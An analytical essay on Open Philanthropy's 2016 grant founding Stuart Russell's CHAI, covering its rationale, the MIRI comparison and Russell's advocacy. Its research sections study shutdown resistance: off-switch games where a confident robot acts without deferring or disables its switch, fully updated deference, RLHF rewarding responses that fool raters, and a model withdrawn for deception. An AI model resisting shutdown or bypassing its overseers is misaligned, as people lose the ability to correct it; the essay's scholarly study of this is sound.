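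A well-known professor can also reach the press and officials. Invitations and interviews are easy to count, but they only show that people were willing to listen. Evidence of influence is rare for any public figure, and here it would have to show that an official made a decision, or someone changed their opinion, because of something Russell said.

Finally, Russell's reputation lowered the risk that Open Philanthropy would pay for poor research. Most of its staff were not computer scientists, but someone who has done good work for thirty years will probably continue to do so. Open Philanthropy could check the quality of the center's papers by giving them to outside experts who don't share Russell's views, ideally with the names removed. It arranged a similar review in 2016, but for MIRI's work.

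### The comparison with MIRI

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in August 2016, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September as the largest it had received.

The review behind that grant was thorough. MIRI chose five of its recent results for review, most of them about how an ideal reasoner should handle logical statements that it lacks the computing power to settle. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisors on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a full day to compare impressions.

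Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though one paper, on software that checks mathematical proofs, impressed its outside reviewer. Together, the results seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was studying would be crucial, and agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time to talk enough with its researchers.

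Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, for several reasons. Its staff were unsure of their own verdict, partly because so few people were qualified to give one, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisors. They thought MIRI would increase the number of technical people working on the risks. They also wanted to reward it for having written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001.

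Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It chose $500,000 because that amount would "most accurately signal our attitude". It saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it fully. The amount was therefore partly a message to other donors and AI researchers.

The later grants to MIRI complicate the comparison with CHAI:

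| Grant | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.50 million |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| MIRI, February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |

CHAI's founding grant was 11 times as large as MIRI's, but only about 2.2 times as large per year. Factors other than credibility explain some of the remaining difference. MIRI already had other donors and more than $2.4 million in reserve, whereas CHAI did not yet exist. The reviewers had also just rated MIRI's research poorly, which would have been a reason for caution no matter who had done the work.

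The difference in scrutiny is more revealing than the difference in amounts. MIRI went through one of the most demanding technical reviews that Open Philanthropy had described in this area, and received one year of support. Russell's center received five years of support, and the grant page mentions conversations with him but no outside review of his research. This is defensible in part because journals and conferences had been reviewing Russell's work for three decades, while MIRI had little contact with academia. But most of that peer review concerned other subjects, so it showed that Russell was an excellent computer scientist but was much weaker evidence that his plans for AI safety were sound.

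Open Philanthropy's staff also believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it. A funder trying to build a field inside machine learning would see that as a direct setback, and would hope that Russell would have the opposite effect.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy closed the gap by raising MIRI's funding to $1.25 million a year, slightly more than CHAI's average (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review of one MIRI result, on "logical induction", by a researcher generally considered outstanding in the machine learning community. The staff were also less worried about sending the wrong signal, since they had by then made several other grants in the area. Most of the advisors' opinions and arguments still left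 them skeptical of MIRI.

So a single endorsement from a respected machine learning researcher was a major reason MIRI's annual funding more than doubled. Karnofsky had resolved a year earlier to read less into missing endorsements, but his organization evidently still gave a lot of weight to the ones it could get. The renewal also suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted some sign from the mainstream that the work was good, which Russell already had, rather than simply preferring professors.

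### The argument with Etzioni

AI researchers and their critics were already trying to show that the experts agreed with them. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, had listed people who took the danger from AI seriously, including only highly cited full professors at good schools and industry scientists of similar rank.

In September 2016, within weeks of CHAI's launch, Etzioni's *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* blamed much of the alarming news coverage on Bostrom. Its evidence about the experts was Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows. About 41 percent of those he contacted replied, according to AI Impacts.

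Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, answered Etzioni that autumn in MIT Technology Review. They argued that a distant danger can still be serious, and pointed out that Etzioni's only question had been about timing, not danger. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and by Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also rejected Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, writing that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down has not forgotten about cheap electricity.

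Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, because a question about dates cannot measure how worried people are. They overreached slightly in suggesting that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Someone who thought superintelligence would probably never arrive, but could not rule it out, might well have chosen "more than 25 years" over "never".

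Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not change his mind about the main question. Russell still got a prompt and courteous answer from a prominent skeptic in a widely read magazine, and readers saw that AI researchers themselves disagreed. That is roughly what a funder could hope for from Russell's standing in the short run.

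The exchange also shows that Russell was not always diplomatic. He and Dafoe called one of Etzioni's arguments "nonsense" and accused him of a personal attack. A respected insider can get away with this more easily than MIRI could, but it risked the kind of feud that had hurt other fields in their early years.

### Objections to the bet

The grant's obvious weakness was that it depended on one person. Russell, then in his mid-fifties, might have fallen ill, lost interest, or spent so much time on public speaking that he neglected his students. The last was a particular danger because Open Philanthropy valued him both as a communicator and as the head of a research center, and he had limited time for both. If he had damaged his reputation, he might also have hurt the young field.

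The seven other professors offered some protection, since they could have kept students and projects going without Russell. But the grant page gives reasons for confidence only in Russell, and none of the others had a comparable public role in AI safety. Later large grants to other academics, such as Bengio, offered better protection.

People can also mistake prestige for good judgment about what to study. Karnofsky himself had concluded that no mainstream academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. If he was right, eminence in computer science was only modest evidence that Russell had picked the right direction. Students often take up their supervisor's problems, so if Russell's approach was a dead end, some of the best recruits to the field might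 have spent years on it.

Open Philanthropy's interest in field-building partly justifies the bet, since it wanted trained people more than any particular result. But this defense works only if students are free to drop Russell's ideas when they stop looking promising. A funder can check that fairly easily by counting how many of the center's theses are unrelated to his approach.

The $5,555,550 could instead have paid for about 30 three-year projects of the size typical in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Or it could have supported two professors for five years, with some left over, at $500,000 a year each, the amount Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for good, though not the very best, academics in the area. Two professors at different universities would have made the field less dependent on Russell, and might have disagreed with each other usefully.

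Small projects had mostly failed to attract the leading machine learning groups, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew of nobody else as senior as Russell who cared as much about the risks from AI. They were also short of good grants to make, so his center probably did not take money from another strong candidate in 2016. Open Philanthropy could have saved the money for better options, but waiting would have delayed the training of new researchers. That was a serious drawback for a funder that saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, since even a student who started in 2016 would not finish until about 2021.

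### Russell as a communicator since 2016

Open Philanthropy judged that Russell communicated well, which is easier to check than most of its reasoning because he has spent much of the past decade speaking to the public. In 2017 he worked with the Future of Life Institute on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of drones that assassinate political opponents, and presented it at a United Nations meeting on weapons.

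His book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. In a New York Times article that month, quoted in *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), he told readers to forget the film plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. The actual problem, he wrote, was that people give machines objectives, and a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve whatever objective it has. (The danger, on this view, is that the objective will be wrong.)

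Open Philanthropy recommended $17,000 for a firm called Press Shop to promote Russell's book, with Dewey as the grant investigator. This is the clearest case of the funder paying directly for Russell's public outreach. The sum was about 0.3 percent of the founding grant and too small to explain much of the attention the book received.

*Book Review* (2020), published on Slate Star Codex, described almost exactly the effect that Open Philanthropy had wanted. The reviewer thought Russell's *Human Compatible* was important partly as "crystallized proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled that role before, but Bostrom was a philosopher, and his book was full of outlandish scenarios. Russell covered much of the same ground, but he started from familiar problems such as social media and self-driving cars and made the subject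 sound normal. The reviewer could imagine his mother reading the book and agreeing with it.

This testimony is friendly, since the reviewer already believed in the cause and Russell's book cites his blog. He also saw a drawback to the normality. He thought the chapter on misuse made present-day dangers such as fake videos sound worse than the evidence warranted, and that only a careful reader would notice Russell's qualifications. If he was right, some readers accepted the argument about future AI because they had accepted a weaker one about current AI.

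More invitations followed. Carnegie Council (2020) interviewed Russell about self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and governance. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's best-known annual lecture series, speaking four times on living with AI. The publicity doesn't seem to have hurt his scientific reputation. He had already won the Computers and Thought Award, and in 2022 he became the second person to win both main research awards of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Engineering both elected him in 2025. Karnofsky had once heard that AI researchers were afraid to discuss the subject, but Russell discussed it constantly and still received the field's highest honors.

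Russell's message became more drastic over the same period. In 2014 he had written that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that he thought such regulation infeasible and misdirected. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He later signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. In January 2025 he wrote in Newsweek that the race to build human-level AI was "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

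These campaigns bear out Karnofsky's 2016 worry about premature regulation only if one thinks the regulation is premature, and AI had advanced enormously in the meantime. Open Philanthropy backed Russell partly because he speaks well, but it could not decide what he would say ten years later.

Russell's court testimony in 2026 is a good example of access without much visible influence. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he was the only expert witness Musk's side called to discuss AI technology directly. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, he explained the risks of a race to build very capable AI, but his testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken a specific promise. Piedmont Exedra reported that the judge had told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety of AI". The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury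 rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict is weak evidence of how persuasive Russell was, because the jury did not have to decide whether he was right.

Russell was still in demand in autumn 2026. When OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests had shown it to be deceptive, he told The Information, "I think it's about time," in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said in the same interview that he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People had taken it to mean that machines must know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. This is a significant admission for an effective communicator, since the phrase had spread through the field and was the first research topic listed on CHAI's grant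 page.

In November he warned in an Estonian interview that freely downloadable models might soon help people make biological weapons (Daily Baltic, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands*, 2026). He also spoke in India, where Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) connected his warnings about AI agents with recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

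It is hard to say how much of this Open Philanthropy can take credit for. Russell was writing for newspapers and signing open letters before he had a center, and he would surely have continued. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could plausibly say that it knew of no equally senior academic as focused on these risks as Russell, but ten years later it would have several to choose from. Bengio, for example, one of the founders of deep learning, told CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) that society was not ready for what was coming.

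## What research was the money meant to support?

Open Philanthropy gave Russell almost complete freedom to choose the research. Its grant page lists four topics in value alignment that the center "may focus on", without an order of priority, a schedule or required results.

One topic was how to learn human values from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video. A robot that watches its owner cook dinner sees very little of what the owner cares about. Books and films contain far more evidence because they show people pursuing goals, regretting choices and judging one another. But this evidence is harder to interpret. For example, a crime novel describes murders that its readers would not want a machine to imitate.

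CHAI might also study goals that depend on terms that are only partly observable and partly defined. The grant page's examples are "health" and "death". No instrument measures health directly, so a medical system has to rely on symptoms and test results. It might improve the results without making the patient healthier. The word is also vague, so doctors could disagree about whether someone with well-controlled diabetes is healthy.

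A third topic was the structure of human values, given that people have limited time to think and often contradict themselves. A chess player who loses was usually trying to win, but a program that assumed people always choose the best available move would infer that the player wanted to lose. The subject was a natural fit for Tom Griffiths, the psychologist on the founding team.

The remaining questions were closer to philosophy: what an ideal value system would look like, how to trade off one person's interests against another's, and whether values are stable in the long run. A household robot might have to serve two people who disagree about how warm to keep the house. If it serves them for decades, their values may also change, perhaps because of the robot.

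The list includes inverse reinforcement learning but not the assistance game, which developed from it and is the idea most closely associated with CHAI.

### From watching people to helping them

Inverse reinforcement learning works out what reward would explain observed behavior. If a commuter regularly drives an extra ten minutes to avoid a motorway, a program might infer that avoiding the motorway is worth at least ten minutes to that person. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a program that used the method to learn aerobatic helicopter flight from a skilled pilot's maneuvers.

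In June 2016, two months before the founding grant, four Berkeley researchers, including Russell, published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which pointed out two flaws in using this method for value alignment. First, a robot should not simply adopt the goals it infers. If it sees a person reach for coffee every morning, it should help the person get coffee, not want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person's preferences.

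The other flaw is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, but efficient behavior can be a poor way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and the robot should be able to ask what a button does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore modeled the problem as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. In each round, both players see the state of the world and choose an action. They then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches the human act. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected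 total reward. Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either.

In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that initially considered every value of θ equally likely would infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 and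 raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also shows that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot has to track only the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than cooperative games in general, but they are still very hard.

### The off-switch game

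An assistance game might also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question and acknowledges support from CHAI and the Open Philanthropy Project. It appeared in November, so it was an early product of the center, and the funder could not have relied on it as a published result in August.

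The robot has three choices about one possible action. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. It doesn't need a rule about obedience, because a press of the switch is evidence that the action was bad.

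But people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Deferring is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4, because a robot that acts at once is wrong 40 percent of the time. It should therefore defer to anyone who is wrong less often.

It follows that a more confident robot demands a more reliable human. With a human who errs 10 percent of the time, the values are as follows:

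| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

A robot should sometimes ignore a human. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. According to the paper, an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, but making a robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety would leave it too unsure of what people want to be much use.

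### Wrong models of people

These results assume that the robot reasons from a correct model of what the human might want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) showed what can happen when the model contains a programming error. In Carey's example, the robot has a 10 percent chance of having a reward formula with one sign reversed, so that it counts a disaster as a large benefit. Half the time, the relevant action would lose the human 50, but the faulty robot values it at 54 and takes it whatever the human says. This happens in 5 percent of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, while the most the human can gain in any game is 2.

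Giving the human a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the command. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average gain of 0.9, but the losses return if the robot can find a route that avoids the button. Carey argued that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being correct. This objection is strong, and it applies when people would most need the switch.

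One reply is to give the robot a richer model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. Designers who are unsure should therefore err on the side of including extra features. This helps with omissions, but it would not catch Carey's reversed sign, and nobody can list everything that might matter.

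CHAI researchers also worked on modeling the human more realistically. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that doesn't assume the human is perfectly rational. The robot still needs an accurate model of the mistakes people make.

Later work from CHAI itself found a problem that remains even when the human is perfectly rational. In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the two players different information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The payoffs of running the code are:

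| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In these games the assistant bypasses the human for the human's benefit, but an observer might be unable to distinguish this from the behavior of a faulty machine. Capable AI systems will often know things that their users do not.

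### When the machine has nothing left to learn

MIRI had a more basic objection. If a machine defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument with a machine that considers three possible goals equally likely. It begins to pursue one of them, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that this goal was wrong, which leaves two. Letting the programmers take over may now look better than a compromise between the two, because the programmers know which is correct. But the machine could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

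The objection can be illustrated with the numbers from the off-switch game. If the robot could disable its switch and then find out for certain, without losing any value, whether the action was good, this would be worth 6. That is the same as deferring to a perfect human and more than the 5 it would get from deferring to one who errs 10 percent of the time. Russell and his co-authors had listed as a limitation that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information, and had written that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

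People lose nothing by this if the robot learns what they want. The danger is that it might become confident of something false. In 2022, Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued about this possibility in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability. If it started with a broad enough range of possible goals, he said, it would keep acting cautiously and asking permission. He added that a machine whose final goal was wrong by only 0.1 percent would still probably serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

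Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. If somebody found the right rule, the machine would be safe because it had the right goal, but it still would not let people switch it off.

Yudkowsky was right that uncertainty does not guarantee that a system will let itself be switched off if its designers have made a serious mistake in the learning rule. Russell was also right that this is no reason to return to fixed goals, which are even less likely to be correct. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how likely such a mistake was, which neither could show.

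Later mathematical work has clarified what deference requires. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine playing an assistance game will shut down when asked if, among other conditions, people never request shutdown unnecessarily and the machine knows everything they have observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the machine's task. That is closer to Carey's position than to the original hope that uncertainty alone would produce obedience.

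### The gap between theory and neural networks

Even a perfect theory of assistance would be hard to apply to the AI systems that companies build. Programmers train a large neural network by adjusting it until its outputs score well. They do not write its reasoning, so they cannot simply insert a probability distribution over what the user wants. A network might learn to ask permission because asking scored well in training, without representing any uncertainty about human goals.

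In the 2022 exchange, Russell replied that this objection applied only to deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods people can program directly. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves.

Developers of AI assistants mostly used a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the model to produce responses that the program scores highly. This resembles Russell's proposal because the objective comes from human judgments instead of a programmer's formula. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argued that RLHF gives the model little reason to remain uncertain about a user's goals or to ask questions, and that it can reward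 responses that fool the people judging them. In an assistance game, the machine does well only if it satisfies the person's actual preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that researchers had nevertheless neglected assistance games because planning under so much uncertainty seemed computationally impossible and because the machine needed a realistic model of human behavior. Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals.

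### Assistance games since 2025

*AssistanceZero* went far beyond those experiments. Russell, Anca Dragan and their colleagues developed an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method mostly failed, because the assistant lost points for each misplaced block and learned to build almost nothing. The new method trains a network to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, and uses AlphaZero-style search to choose the assistant's actions. Russell had suggested this kind of combination in 2022.

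The assistant built about 26 percent of the house when working with a simulated human, and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only about 3 percent. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant could also learn from corrections. When a participant removed a block or two from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed others.

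The experiment shows that assistance games can work with complicated goals, but it does not show that they are better than RLHF, which the researchers could not easily apply to Minecraft. The assistant's task was also clearer than most human goals, since every house had an exact plan. The paper acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy's funding for CHAI, though by 2025 this probably came from a later grant.

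*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, advanced the theory by studying a human and an assistant who must learn to understand each other over many rounds. It gave the first efficient methods proven to earn the pair, over time, at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm as well, which real users are unlikely to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related difficulty: what a robot should infer from a single human action depends on the human's whole strategy.

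Researchers have also begun to apply the framework to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses it to decide when to ask the user a question. The program has a language model list several things the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The method depends on the language model to list the right interpretations, but it needs no retraining, which partly answers the objection that assistance games cannot be combined with large neural networks.

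The same researchers found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased. This suggests that better reasoning alone won't produce the behavior Russell wanted.

Others doubt that an assistant needs to infer goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training assistants to leave people with more choices. A coding assistant trained this way writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the user. This avoids some errors from guessing a person's goal wrongly, although people do not always need more choices.

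Leading AI laboratories have adopted the general idea of learning objectives from people, but there is little public evidence that any of them trains its main models by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues described, as future work, how this might be done. Chat messages would be the players' actions, and a second language model would judge whether the user's task was complete.

### Did the agenda matter to the decision?

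Open Philanthropy's decision seems to have rested much more on the people than on this agenda. The field-building reasons on its grant page would apply to almost any competent group working on AI safety, and it did not argue there that inverse reinforcement learning would succeed. It forecast CHAI's spending and reputation, not its research results. When it renewed its support in 2021, it again justified the money with the research and student training that CHAI could add, and did not name a favored approach.

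The agenda still had to be credible, because Russell's reputation would hardly have been enough if he had proposed to spend the money on computer vision. It helped that learning people's values from their behavior was among the concrete problems Karnofsky already had in mind.

The technical objections therefore weaken the case for assistance games more than the case for the grant. Most of them appeared after August 2016, but the funder could already have foreseen that any single approach might fail, and it did not tie the money to one. The grant page lists no condition that would have stopped CHAI's researchers from switching from assistance games to language models.

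## How was the grant sized and structured, and what did the funder predict?

The founding grant was large for AI safety in 2016 but small beside what Russell hoped to build. Averaged over five years, $5,555,550 comes to $1.11 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's grant page, Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later about $7 million a year. An average year of the grant compares with these budgets as follows:

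| Russell's estimate | Share the grant would cover | Left to find |
|---|---|---|
| First year, low: $1.5 million | 74% | $0.39 million |
| First year, high: $2 million | 56% | $0.89 million |
| Full size: $7 million | 16% | $5.89 million |

Russell may not have had to spend the money evenly. But if he had used $2 million in the first year, he would have had only $0.89 million for each of the other four, when he wanted the center to grow. If a doctoral student cost $75,000 a year including tuition, an average year of the grant would support about 15 students, with nothing left for postdocs, staff or workshops.

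Open Philanthropy did not explain how it arrived at the amount. In December 2016, it told individual donors that when it paid for an organization's most important needs and left others unmet, it often set the exact figure "non-systematically and somewhat arbitrarily". The CHAI grant may well have been one of those cases.

### Russell's other funding

The grant page lists three other sources of money for Russell and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, probably from its 2015 competition; about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation.

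The Leverhulme money was spread over ten years, at $150,000 a year. Over the five years of the founding grant, the three sources together came to about $1.37 million, or $274,000 a year. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would. Even if he had put all of it into the center, the center would have had $1.39 million a year including the founding grant, less than his low estimate for the first year.

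Open Philanthropy also understood that Russell would not plan to announce a center of this kind without substantial additional funding. This is the grant page's main claim about what would have happened without the grant. It presumably came from Russell, who had an obvious interest in the answer, but the figures support it, because a professor with little uncommitted money cannot promise students and postdocs several years of pay.

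The claim is only about the center, though. Russell and his colleagues were already publishing on assistance games and would surely have continued that research in some form. The word "substantial" is also too vague to show how much he needed. Perhaps $3 million would have been enough to launch CHAI, in which case the rest of the grant only made the center bigger or more secure.

### The National Science Foundation application

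Russell had one large application pending with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's academic computer science. Its "Expeditions" program gives a few very large grants to teams of researchers. For that round, NSF's *Expeditions in Computing* set deadlines of 2 May 2016 for preliminary proposals and 18 January 2017 for full ones, so Russell had probably completed only the first stage when Open Philanthropy made its decision. The funder knew that the competition was stiff and expected no result until at least a few months after the January deadline, and it went ahead without waiting for one.

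That was the right choice, because none of the NSF's three awards went to Russell. The NSF announced them around 1 March 2018, eighteen months after CHAI opened. *NSF invests $30 million to pursue transformative advances at frontiers of computing* (Wright, 2018) lists the winners as Ion Stoica, for a different large AI project at Berkeley, on systems that make secure decisions on live data; Frederic Chong of Chicago, for quantum computing; and Ashutosh Sabharwal of Rice, for medical imaging with scattered light.

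Open Philanthropy also seems to have misunderstood the terms. Its grant page describes a possible $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or at most $1 million a year. But according to Wright, each winner got $10 million over five years, or $2 million a year. North Dakota State University's *NSF Expeditions in Computing*, a notice about the following round, gives the same amount as the maximum. A win would therefore have been worth at least twice as much per year as the grant page implied.

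The founding grant would still have been useful if Russell and his partners had won the other grant. With both, they would have had about $3.1 million a year, less than half of the $7 million Russell thought the center could eventually use.

### Why five years?

Open Philanthropy made a long commitment because it thought this would help Russell recruit. That is plausible, since students choosing a PhD program want to know that their funding will last. But a five-year grant fully covers only the students who start right away. A student who arrived in 2018 would have been about three years into a doctorate when the grant ended, and would then have depended on savings, a renewal or another donor.

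The long commitment also gave Open Philanthropy fewer chances to reconsider. MIRI's grant the same month was for only one year. Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew that grant once, but it would probably reassess MIRI in depth after two years. To keep funding MIRI after that, it would likely need a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The CHAI page has no comparable plan. Its only checkpoint is a two-year forecast, and Open Philanthropy did not say what it would do if the forecast failed.

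### Terms that Open Philanthropy did not publish

The grant page has no payment schedule, overhead rate or list of conditions. It also doesn't show how Berkeley would share the money with the collaborators at Cornell and Michigan, if it shared any. There was presumably some kind of contract. Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that a "recommended" grant was one that an investigator had proposed and he and Cari Tuna had approved. The recommendation was generally conditional on a final grant agreement and due diligence.

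Universities keep part of most research grants as overhead to pay for buildings and administration. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* now limits overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. If the same rule had applied in 2016 and Berkeley had charged the maximum, the center would have had $5,050,500 for its own work, or $1.01 million a year.

Open Philanthropy may have decided to give the center $1 million a year for five years and then increased the total to allow for overhead. Subtracting 10% for overhead from the $5,555,550 grant leaves $4,999,995, five dollars short of $5 million. This is only a guess from the arithmetic, but $1 million a year is a more natural sum to choose than $1,111,110.

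### The grant in proportion

CHAI's grant was about half of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk in 2016. Karnofsky put the total at about $11 million, including $5.56 million for CHAI, $2.4 million for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, about $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and $500,000 for MIRI. These figures count multi-year grants in full, so CHAI probably did not receive half of the money paid out that year.

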